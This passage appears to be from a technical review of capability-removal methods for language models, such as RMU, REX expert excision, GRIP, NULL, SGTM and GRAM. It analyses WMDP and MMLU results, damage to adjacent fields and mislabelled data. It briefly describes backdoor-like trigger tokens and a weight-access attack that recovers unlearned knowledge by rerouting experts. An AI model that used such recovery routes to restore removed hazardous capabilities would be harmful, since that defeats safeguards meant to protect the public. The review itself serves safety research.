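Li and colleagues designed the push to make the vectors so large that later layers have trouble processing them. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the effect another way. If the vectors for all forget tokens end up at the same point, later layers can't distinguish them, so the model gives the same answer whichever of those tokens is in its input.

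RMU changes only three layers and deletes nothing. On Mixtral-8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, it lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 74.8% to 34.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 67.1%. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the activations of unlearned models, and these did only slightly better than guessing. But they concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes so few layers.

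RMU can also cause collateral loss that ordinary benchmarks miss. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that a single token from the forget data in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave. They compare such tokens to the triggers in a backdoor attack, in which a model is trained to go wrong whenever a certain word appears. Adding a little random noise to the vectors for general text during unlearning made the models less sensitive to these tokens. The cleanup in REX uses the RMU loss without this noise, so its excised models may have the same weakness.

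### Qwen3.5 with biosecurity, stage by stage

Jin and colleagues measured Qwen3.5 after each step:

| Stage | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Copies added and router trained | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Remaining model cleaned up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Copies put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

The last row shows the full model, which approved users would get. The abstract reports that deletion lowers WMDP accuracy by 48.4 points, which is the difference between the last two rows. The model lost 5.2 points on MMLU, nearly half of them before deletion.

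Deletion came first and lowered WMDP accuracy by only 18.9 points. The cleanup then lowered it by another 30.5. Deletion lowers accuracy by 48.4 points only in a model whose other parts have already had the cleanup.

The copies can reverse the effect of the cleanup partly because the cleanup changed only layers 7 to 9 and left the copies alone. With the copies in place, biosecurity tokens probably pass through those layers mostly through the copies and come out usable. The tokens otherwise go through experts that RMU trained to scramble them. If so, the copies restore access to knowledge elsewhere in the model as well as supplying their own. Restoring the copies in only those three layers would show how much of the 48.4 points comes from this restored access.

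The scores before the cleanup better show what only the copied experts hold. Deleting these experts removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Copying, training and deletion together removed about 35% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, while the whole procedure, including the cleanup, removed 87%. The 35% is not far above the 26% that DeepSeek-R1 lost on science questions when Dong and colleagues deleted its existing science experts, though the models and tests differ.

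The pattern is similar in the other settings. These are WMDP accuracies for the domain in question:

| Model and domain | Original | Copies added | Copies deleted | Then cleaned up | Cleanup of the original, no deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 83.2 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 83.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.9 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 48.5 |
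| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 30.9 |

The cleanup lowered the score more than deletion did in all six settings, although the drops were nearly equal on Qwen3.5 with cybersecurity. On Gemma 4 with cybersecurity, deletion lowered the score by 1.5 points and the cleanup lowered it by 18.7.

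For the last column, Jin and colleagues applied the same cleanup to the original model, without copying or deleting anything. For biosecurity on Qwen3.5, this lowered WMDP accuracy to 41.6% and left MMLU at 81.8%. Adding the copying, training and deletion lowered WMDP accuracy by a further 9.2 points, but it also lowered MMLU by 4.6 points, with much of the loss in biology and health subjects. In every setting, the full procedure removed 1.5 to 14.9 points more than the cleanup alone but kept less MMLU accuracy. The stronger argument for deletion is that further training reverses much more of the effect of the cleanup alone than of the full procedure.

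The cleanup can also weaken the version for approved users. On Intern-S2, putting the copies back raised WMDP biology accuracy to only 61.9%, compared with 79.4% before the cleanup and 83.4% in the original model. A virology laboratory would get a considerably worse model than the one the developer started with, at least until ordinary fine-tuning made up most of the difference.

### What the training rules add

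Jin and colleagues repeated the training on Intern-S2 with some of the rules left out. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy before and after deletion, without the cleanup, and MMLU after deletion:

| Rules used | Before deletion | After deletion | Difference | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 | 83.3 |
| Separate learning, copies hidden on general text | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 | 83.6 |
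| Separate learning, routing losses | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 | 82.2 |
| All three | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 | 82.3 |

They conclude that hiding the copies and adding the routing losses both help to move knowledge out of the original experts. The excised model does score lowest when all three rules apply, but only because the model was already worse at biosecurity before deletion. Deletion itself lowers the score by 15.1 points, compared with 15.8 under separate learning alone. The lower starting score helps with removal but not with separation, because approved users lose that knowledge too. Each row is a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

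All four versions start from the same model, in which the originals are already weakened. Deleting the copies before any training would show how much of the fall comes from the weakening alone.

### The random-expert control and the average loss

Jin and colleagues ran their control, deleting random original experts from Intern-S2, at the same stage, before the cleanup. WMDP accuracy stayed between 77.9% and 80.1% in all five random draws, compared with 64.3% after they deleted the copies, so an unlucky draw can't explain the gap. But the control supports only the 15.1-point drop from deletion at this stage, not the 32.3-point drop they report for deletion after the cleanup, much of which may come from RMU.

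The control was also easy to pass, because random experts handle little of the biosecurity text. A harder test would be to delete the eight experts per layer that REX would have copied from the original model, without any training. If accuracy again fell to about 64%, the copying and training would have added little to the removal.

Deletion changed most general benchmark scores very little. The median change across 48 comparisons was 0.6 points, and 34 of them showed a change below one point. All 48 use the full model as the reference, and half were made after further fine-tuning. For the 24 made before it, the median loss is 2.9 points when measured from the original model instead. The comparison that Jin and colleagues emphasise therefore leaves out most of the loss in general performance from REX.

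The clearest exception is Gemma 4 with cybersecurity, where deletion lowered the GSM8K and WMDP scores by 9.5 points each. The cleanup may have caused much of the GSM8K drop. Its learning rate here was twenty times the rate used on the other two models, and deletion alone had barely changed the WMDP score. A GSM8K score taken after deletion but before the cleanup would settle this.

### Comparison with nine unlearning methods

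Jin and colleagues claim that REX removes about as much hazardous knowledge as the strongest of nine unlearning methods. They excluded any method that had collapsed, meaning the resulting model scored less than half as high as the original model on at least one general benchmark. This ruled out five of the nine methods in all three cybersecurity settings.

The two strongest rivals are RMU, which they tuned separately from the cleanup, and PDU. PDU pushes the model towards evenly spread predictions on hazardous text while holding its loss on general text below a set limit. Each cell gives WMDP, MMLU and GSM8K accuracy, in that order. Lower is better for WMDP and higher for the other two:

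| Model and domain | REX | RMU | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 32.4 / 77.2 / 83.3 | 44.1 / 82.4 / 84.7 | 47.8 / 78.2 / 67.7 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 29.6 / 81.0 / 83.8 | 37.4 / 84.3 / 86.1 | 54.8 / 83.8 / 87.1 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 33.6 / 68.7 / 66.0 | 29.2 / 70.0 / 68.4 | 69.4 / 73.3 / 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 / 80.7 / 83.2 | 27.5 / 81.8 / 76.9 | 42.4 / 81.9 / 76.0 |
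| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 / 84.1 / 83.9 | 35.7 / 84.8 / 85.0 | 27.8 / 84.7 / 85.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 / 71.9 / 53.6 | 26.8 / 72.6 / 65.4 | 25.1 / 73.7 / 69.8 |

The claim about removal is fair. REX has the lowest WMDP score of any usable method in three of the six settings and is within 5 points of the lowest in the other three. But RMU and PDU both preserve more of the model's MMLU score than REX in all six. On Gemma 4, both beat REX on all three measures for cybersecurity. RMU also does so for biosecurity, though it loses 7 points on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, while REX loses one.

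For a developer who will never train the model again, REX is clearly the best choice only if removing as much biosecurity knowledge as possible from Qwen3.5 or Intern-S2 matters more than a few points of MMLU. In the other settings, RMU or PDU gives a similar or better result without adding experts.

Jin and colleagues point out that the best rival varies by setting, whereas REX does well in every setting with one procedure. But they adjusted that procedure for each setting, including how far to weaken the originals, whether the copies learn and how strongly to clean up. They were generous to the rivals in the cybersecurity setting, where they kept each rival's checkpoint with the largest gap between MMLU and WMDP scores.

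None of the nine methods was designed for mixtures of experts, where the router can interfere with unlearning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRIP* that unlearning can lower its training loss either by changing the knowledge held in the experts or by changing the router so that hazardous questions no longer reach the experts that contain the answers. Changing the router is easier because one small matrix controls every expert in a layer. The knowledge then stays in the experts, and ordinary questions may also go to the wrong ones.

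Zhu and colleagues measured this by comparing the experts that the router picked for general text before and after unlearning. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to between 0.21 and 0.45. Their remedy, GRIP, restricts each update so that an expert's router score stays the same on general text that already uses that expert. This brought the overlap back to at least 0.94 and raised accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept by up to 89%. They also simulated an attacker who has the weights and forces the model to use the original experts again. The attack recovered 11% of the unlearned knowledge without GRIP and 3% with it.

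REX's cleanup avoids the problem by freezing the routers, but the nine methods compared with it had no such protection. Some of them might have kept more general ability, or removed more knowledge, with GRIP added. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) proposes another method for these models. It selects the experts that matter most for the forget data and gives general text more weight where those experts seldom receive it. This method improved the balance between forgetting and general ability on WMDP, and would be a more demanding comparison for REX than methods built for ordinary networks.

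## Damage to fields close to the removed one

A model that has never learned virology will also be worse at immunology, because many immunology questions are about how the body responds to a virus. Two capabilities are entangled if they share knowledge or skills, so that losing one causes some loss in the other. The second premise of the case for deletion, that the rest of the model works as well without the module, can't be entirely true for entangled fields. The developer needs to know how much of the damage would follow from removing virology by any method and how much comes from a badly placed module.

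### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

A filtered model separates the two. Each term below is a score on the adjacent field:

ordinary − excised = (ordinary − filtered) + (filtered − excised)

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, which comes from not training on the virology papers. The second is the avoidable loss, which arises if the module stored knowledge that is also in other text, or if the rest of the model came to depend on the module.

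"Unavoidable" is slightly too strong, because GRAM could score higher than the filtered model on immunology. The filtered model fails questions that need virology, but it also lacks immunology facts that appeared only in virology papers. GRAM's core learns from about half of the virology batches, so it could keep some of those facts. The size of the first bracket also depends on how much borderline text the filter removes.

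Subjects can overlap in content, but a model can also store them closer together than their content requires. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied only how the model stores them. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text, with biology as the target domain. Under their training rules, biology articles could change only a small set of parameters in each layer, and those parameters were turned off for a tenth of the other articles. The share of training under these rules ranged from none for the first model to all for the sixth. The larger the share, the further apart the models' internal vectors for biology and other text became.

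Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model instead of deleting the biology parameters, and compared the damage to performance on unrelated text when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the damage was about a quarter as large in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. With the third, it was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the uncertainties overlapped.

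Unlearning reduced the models' performance more on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science than on unrelated articles. The unlearning methods also trained on unrelated text to preserve performance on it, but not on text from these adjacent fields. With two of the methods, less entangled models did better on the adjacent fields too, while the results for RMU were unclear. All six models had been trained on the same articles, so at least some of the damage must depend on how a model is trained rather than on the subjects. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed more than entanglement. Deletion might also have different effects from unlearning.

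### Where the loss from REX falls

In REX, Jin and colleagues moved hazardous knowledge into new experts, deleted them and cleaned up the rest of the model. For biosecurity, they split MMLU into ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, and all the others. For cybersecurity, the adjacent group is four computer science subjects with 3% of the questions. The last column gives the adjacent group's share of the total fall in MMLU:

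| Model and domain | Adjacent, original | Adjacent, excised | Others, original | Others, excised | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57% |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 75% |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 58% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 | 58.5 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 40% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 46% |
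| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 27% |

The adjacent subjects fell by 15 to 23 points in every setting, while the others never fell by more than 3. The adjacent subjects account for a smaller share of the total fall for cybersecurity only because that group has so few questions. Qwen3.5 lost 23 points on computer science, but its overall MMLU score fell by 1.7.

The original Intern-S2 with only the cleanup scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects and 84.2% on the rest, compared with 68.2% and 83.2% for the model that was both excised and cleaned. The gaps are 17.6 points and 1.0 point, and weighting them by the share of questions gives the difference in the average:

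0.15 × 17.6 + 0.85 × 1.0 ≈ 3.5

The model's error rate in biology and health rises from 14% to 32%. A summary table would report only the 3.5-point drop, which a reader would probably take for a small loss spread over all subjects.

Some of the loss may be intended. MMLU's virology subject is presumably one of the ten. If it has a tenth of the group's questions and its accuracy fell to chance, it would account for about 6 of the 20 points that Intern-S2 lost in that group compared with the original model. The four computer science subjects presumably include computer security. If that subject has a quarter of the questions and its accuracy fell to chance, it could explain more than half of the group's fall on Qwen3.5 and all of it on Intern-S2.

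### Removed knowledge or damage

Jin and colleagues take the loss in biology and health as a sign that REX removed knowledge. The model that had only the cleanup scored almost as low as the excised model on WMDP's biology questions but still did well in biology and health. They conclude that the cleanup suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves the related knowledge in place, whereas deletion removes both the hazardous and the related knowledge. A model that still knows that much biology is unlikely to have lost nearly everything WMDP tests. Further training also restores more of the cleanup-only model's WMDP score than of the excised model's.

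For a user in medicine who never wanted help with a weapon, the same 20-point loss is damage, because the model now gets many more of her questions wrong. Both descriptions can be accurate, since removing knowledge of how pathogens spread would make a model less dangerous and also less useful in a hospital. Only a filtered model could show how much of the loss was necessary, and Jin and colleagues don't have one.

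Their other results suggest that much of the damage was avoidable. Putting the deleted experts back into Intern-S2 raised its MMLU score by only 1.4 points. Even if the whole gain came from the biology and health subjects, those subjects would have gained only about 9 points (1.4 / 0.15), less than half of the 20.5 they lost. Unless the experts made the other subjects worse, most of the loss therefore remained after they were restored, and must have come from the preparation and cleanup rather than from removing the experts' knowledge. Approved users would get a better model than this restored one, because further fine-tuning raised the full model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 84.1%, close to the original's 85.0%.

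The same fine-tuning raised the excised models' scores in biology and health by 6 to 9 points, although Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science parts from the training data. The models can't have relearned much biology from the remaining data, so they had probably kept some of the missing knowledge in a form they couldn't use.

Damage to nearby fields doesn't reliably show that a capability has been removed. On Gemma 4, the unlearning method RMU lowered the biology and health score to 60.4%, close to REX's 59.8%, although RMU deletes nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the RMU model's score on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, from 29.2% to 60.8%, a much larger rebound than REX's.

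### Deleting one Wikipedia article

Retraining a model without a single article is more practical than retraining a commercial model without a whole field, and it allows the comparison missing from REX. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. They call this kind of model a NULL. In each MLP block, 500 neurons form a shared backbone that runs on every article. Another 8,000 form a pool, and a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 of them for each article. The other pool neurons are off while the model trains on that article.

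No one specifies which neurons should store which facts. When a fact appears in only one article, both the backbone and the 100 pool neurons that run on that article start to learn it. Training on the other articles also changes the backbone, which partly overwrites the fact. Each pool neuron runs on only one article in 80, so it is subject to much less interference and learns the fact sooner. Once the model predicts the fact well, the gradient shrinks, so the backbone learns little more of it. When many articles repeat a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the backbone.

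To test what the model knows, Ghosal and colleagues turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated a truth ratio:

truth ratio = probability of the right answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

They adjusted the probabilities for the length of each answer and counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. To remove an article, they replaced its neurons with those of the most similar other article and ran the model.

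Truth ratios hardly changed for 200 facts that also appear in other articles, but most fell close to zero for 200 facts found only in the removed article. Some of the latter stayed high, but a model retrained without the article could also predict those facts, either from general knowledge or from a similar article. Removal with NULLs broadly matched retraining on every kind of fact, so it caused little avoidable loss. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged facts in similar articles about as quickly as those in the target article.

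This is good evidence that avoidable loss can be small. It doesn't show how much immunology a model must lose with virology, because other articles still support nearly all the shared facts after one article is removed. Removing every virology article would remove many of those supporting articles too.

Ghosal and colleagues also removed a larger topic, the seven Harry Potter books, from a second model in which the books shared a single set of pool neurons. After the removal, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never been trained on them. But the researchers tested only the books, not an adjacent field such as other fantasy novels.

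In all these tests, the researchers switched neurons off without erasing them. They point out that a developer could permanently set an article's neurons to zero, but other articles use those neurons too. With 6 million articles each using 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, every neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Erasing one article's neurons would remove about 1 in 80 of the neurons used by every other article, and erasing 80 articles would remove about 63% of them. To erase a whole field, a developer would therefore need to give it one set of neurons from the start, as with the books, and the field would then have something close to an ordinary module.

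### Capabilities without a boundary

Virology and immunology overlap, but a reader could still classify most papers as one or the other. It is harder to separate out a capability such as writing fluent text, because nearly every task uses it.

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove 24 capabilities, one at a time, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. SCALPEL edits weights and doesn't delete a module. It trains a low-rank adapter to make right and wrong answers equally likely on the target task, while a penalty keeps the adapter's output small on general text. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the model finds the right answer more likely than a wrong one. The original model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.12:

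| Capability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5 | 57.5 | 11.05 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 11.11 |
| Dialogue | 82.5 | 0.0 | 13.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 | 24.1 | 17.18 |
| Language generation | 100.0 | 77.8 | 50.60 |

Removing translation left perplexity essentially unchanged, and the model's average score on a separate set of questions covering all 24 capabilities rose slightly, from 49.7% to 51.3%. Removing language generation raised perplexity to 50.60, so the model gave the right token less than a quarter of its earlier probability on average. The average score across the 24 capabilities fell to 41.5%. Removing language generation did far more damage than removing translation, even though it lowered accuracy on the targeted capability less. The model still answered 77.8% of the language generation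 questions correctly.

Fu and colleagues suggest that generation depends on circuitry that many abilities share, and that their method may have removed too much. In addition, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is very close to the ability they were trying to remove. The rise in perplexity is therefore hardly collateral loss when the target is language generation, because almost everything a language model does is part of that target.

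The translation result is also weaker than it looks. The published examples are single-word translations, such as the French for "cat", and the test had at most 40 of them. Perplexity on English Wikipedia would not reveal most damage to foreign languages. On the maths test, a model that had lost its arithmetic would choose the right answer about half the time. This one always chose the wrong answer, so it may still be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

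In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between facts and general operations in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. With these they found groups of features that work together, then set one group at a time to zero. The intact model had answered every question in their three tasks correctly.

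Zeroing groups for facts about countries, such as capitals and currencies, left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verb changes, and at 93% on translation. Zeroing groups for verb changes, such as forming the past tense or finding a synonym, lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks. Many tasks probably involve changing a word according to an instruction, whereas the capital of China is needed only for questions about China.

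The difference may be partly due to how Deng and colleagues chose the groups. They had trouble isolating the verb changes and had to combine several groups to represent one change, so they may have switched off unrelated features too. Their tests were also small, with 10 countries, 11 words to translate and 8 verbs.

Deleting a module for facts about particular viruses should damage nearby fields less than deleting a module for designing experiments. Cybersecurity is probably a difficult case, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one.

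### Choosing the adjacent tests

Tests for adjacent damage should cover several kinds of closeness to the target, including shared subject matter and shared skills. After removing virology, a developer should test immunology, general biology and medicine, and score each separately. Shared skills are easier to overlook. After removing cybersecurity, a developer should test whether the model can still write and debug ordinary programs. After removing virology, they should test whether it can still interpret a laboratory experiment on plants.

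Removing a field can damage a model's answers to harmless questions that share the field's vocabulary. *RA²* (2026) reports that some unlearned models stay close to the original on MMLU but do much worse on a harmless task when the prompt mentions something near the removed domain. One of its examples is an elementary biology question whose answer is "chlorophyll". A developer could ask such a question twice, once alone and once after a sentence that cites a virology paper. If the unlearned model's performance changes more than the original model's does, the added words would be the cause, since both versions of the question need the same knowledge. In a mixture of experts, words such as "virus" could also send a harmless question to the deleted experts' replacements.

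A field can be close to the removed one inside the model even if nobody would think to connect them. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares retained examples by how close their internal vectors are to those of the forget data, and finds that the closest examples lose the most after unlearning. A developer can measure this distance in the full model before deleting anything. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing each pair of forget data and test data in advance to find where damage is likely.

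The developer should choose the tests and decide which fields count as adjacent before the deletion. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a field adjacent only after its score has fallen, or to exclude an inconvenient subject by reclassifying it as part of the target. In REX, moving virology or computer security from the adjacent group to the target would change the apparent damage.

Each field also needs enough test questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) acknowledges that its adjacent test sets are small, which limits how precisely it can measure adjacent loss. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval is about 9 points either way, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 3 points either way. If training a filtered version of the full model is too expensive, the developer can train two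 small models, one ordinary and one filtered, and run the same tests on both. This would give at least a rough idea of which losses to expect from any method.

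## Target data that is mislabelled or lies on the boundary

All the results for GRAM so far come from text with accurate labels. A commercial training corpus is too large for experts to read, so developers label it with keyword lists and small classifiers, which make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A developer who filtered with it would discard over 8% of the training data, more than half of it harmless, and still miss 2% of the hazardous text.

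Even a perfect classifier would have trouble with documents that have no single right label. An encyclopedia article on cholera belongs to medicine, but it also explains how a bacterium's toxin acts on cells. The model loses some medical knowledge if the developer removes the article, and learns some biology if the developer keeps it.

Both problems could make the third premise, that the rest of the model cannot do the task, false. If a filter misses some target text, that text trains the whole model. Deleting a module could work better than filtering here, but only if what the model learns from the missed text is also stored in the module.

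### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking, or SGTM, with this problem in mind. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target domain, which in their main experiment is one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. These parameters are the module, and all the others are the core. Training then depends on the label:

| Text | What runs | What learns |
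|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Core and module | Module only |
| Labelled as general | Core only | Core only |
| Unlabelled | Core and module | Core and module |

On target text, the software computes all the gradients, then sets the core's to zero before updating the parameters. On general text, it sets the module's parameters to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the core learns to work without them. On unlabelled text, it trains the model normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the module's parameters to zero.

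GRAM's core learns from about half of the labelled virology batches, while SGTM's core learns from none. SGTM also runs the module on much more of the general text than GRAM does, because developers can leave most of that text unlabelled. In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues treated only a tenth of the general text as certainly general.

The first version of gradient routing, by Cloud and colleagues, blocks the training signal at the neurons' outputs instead of at the parameters. A blocked signal cannot travel further back, so earlier parts of the network receive a distorted gradient. The weights that carry a neuron's output onward come after the block, so they still learn from the target text. That version also covers only some of the layers, and the others learn from all the data. SGTM leaves the signal intact and discards only the unwanted updates.

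### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They didn't add any labelling errors, because articles on other topics already contain plenty of biology.

The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the ordinary model, so they trained on more of the remaining text than it did.

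Deletion can leave a few words with absurdly low probabilities, which would inflate the loss. To prevent this, the researchers first fitted a small correction to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary. They then converted each loss into a compute penalty, which is roughly one minus the compute ratio, so a penalty of 38% corresponds to a ratio of 0.62. The curve behind the conversion comes from four ordinary models of different sizes, not from checkpoints of one run. These are the penalties after deletion:

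| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties because the extra text makes them better than the ordinary model at general topics. SGTM's disadvantage relative to them on these topics is therefore larger than 5%. Its general performance corresponds to about 14% less compute than the weak filter's (0.95/1.10).

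SGTM removed the most biology, but its lead is uncertain. The smallest model on the curve used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so SGTM's penalty of 99% is extrapolated, while the filters' penalties of 95% and 96% are within the measured range.

The results are clearer for adjacent subjects. The model trained with SGTM saw the medicine articles that the strict filter removed, and it retained much more of their content than the strictly filtered model while being no better at biology. But compared with the weakly filtered model, it lost a lot of medicine, chemistry and earth science and only slightly more biology. Developers who would otherwise filter strictly therefore have good reason to prefer SGTM, unless general topics matter most to them, while those satisfied with the weak filter's 95% have little reason to switch.

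SGTM had a higher loss on biology than earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were equally good at general topics. This suggests that its higher loss on biology isn't simply the result of being a worse model. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

The module's quality is a bigger concern. Even before deletion, SGTM had an 85% compute penalty on biology, meaning the model did only as well as an ordinary one trained with 15% of the compute. A vetted laboratory would therefore get a full model that had hardly learned the subject. Most of the loss came from the training method, and deletion only lowered the 15% to about 1%.

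A looser version, with a larger module and some shared weights that learn from all text, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. This comes much closer to one model that can serve both kinds of user, but it removes less biology than either filter. A developer who wants access control would therefore not want the version with the strongest removal.

### Hiding the labels on purpose

Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the target. They hid the labels of a random share of the Spanish stories to control the number of labelling errors. Under filtering, these stories stayed in the training data.

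The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, while the SGTM model's loss dropped slowly. With 1% of the Spanish mislabelled, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was about as good as the imperfectly filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

They measure how much of the hidden text reaches the core with a quantity called leakage:

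leakage = target tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / hidden target tokens

In one run, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is always 1, because the text a filter misses trains an ordinary model.

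In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was not labelled as Spanish. Leakage was higher in the smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the models are all very small and span only an eightfold range in size, so the results are weak evidence about a commercial model.

The leakage figures may also be too low, because Shilov and colleagues calculated them from losses without the correction for extremely low probabilities that they used in their other tests. If deletion makes the model assign almost no probability to Spanish words, the uncorrected loss could overstate how much of its Spanish ability the model has lost.

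They also varied how often the classifier made the opposite error, labelling English stories as Spanish. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did at almost every combination of error rates, most clearly when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish data. When the classifier found all of it, filtering removed just as much. SGTM usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, especially when the classifier was good, so the case for SGTM weakens as a developer's labels improve.

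### GRAM with half the labels

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on their realistic domains, using models with 400 million parameters, after removing the labels from half of the training text. For filtering and for adapters on a frozen base, they treated unlabelled text as core text, so the base was trained on half of the virology text. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch.

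Getting good results required changing the architecture. The core's MLP blocks shrank to 95% of the ordinary width, and each module shrank from about 10% of that width to 1.25%, so with all four modules on, the model is the same size as an ordinary one.

They don't explain why this was necessary. Half of the core text now trains the core with every module on, much like the setting in which GRAM's core came to depend on its modules, so one likely reason is that smaller modules give the core less to depend on.

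These are the compute ratios with every module or adapter deleted:

| Method | Core | Forgotten domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, half the labels | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering, half the labels | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters, half the labels | about 0.99 | 0.85 |

GRAM is much worse than the other two at the forgotten domains and only slightly worse at core text. The uncertainty in the scores on the forgotten domains is about 0.01, so chance can't explain the gap. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues write in their shorter account that the modules unrelated to a piece of text learned far less from it than the relevant module, although the model had no information about which module was relevant.

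The core scores are harder to interpret. A filtered model with perfect labels scored only 0.92 on core text, which Roland and colleagues attribute to losing what the specialist text teaches about other subjects. But the specialist text is about 1% of the data, and filtered models with perfect labels averaged 0.99 on core text in the 800-million-parameter experiment. Until somebody explains that difference, GRAM's loss of 0.03 here is only a rough estimate.

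### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation that they call absorption. The module first learns some features of the target domain from labelled text. When the model then trains on unlabelled text from the same domain, the module is running and already helps predict it. The remaining error is smaller, which weakens the training signal for the core to learn the same features.

For example, suppose the core and the module each supply part of a prediction, and unlabelled text raises both parts equally until they add up to 1, a complete prediction. If labelled text has already raised the module's part to 0.9 while the core's is still 0, unlabelled text adds 0.05 to each, and deleting the module leaves only 0.05. A filtered model has no module, so unlabelled text that the filter missed would raise its core to 1.

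In practice, the module doesn't get such a head start, because labelled and unlabelled text are mixed during training. If there are equal amounts of each and labelled text trains only the module, the module learns twice as fast as the core, and the core ends up with a third of what is learned. Absorption can leave less in the core if specialised neurons also learn faster. The more active a neuron is, the larger the update to its output weights, so neurons that already react to virology should learn more from the next virology paper.

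This account explains why DEMix, which runs only one expert on each text, fails without full labels. Unlabelled forget stories never reach the forget expert. When any forget stories lacked labels, deleting the forget expert and using the other one made the model better at forget stories.

Cloud and colleagues also looked for absorption across related words. They made a 303-million-parameter model learn the word "California" through a single number in each token's vector. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This fits absorption, but it is weak evidence because language models usually give related words similar vectors anyway.

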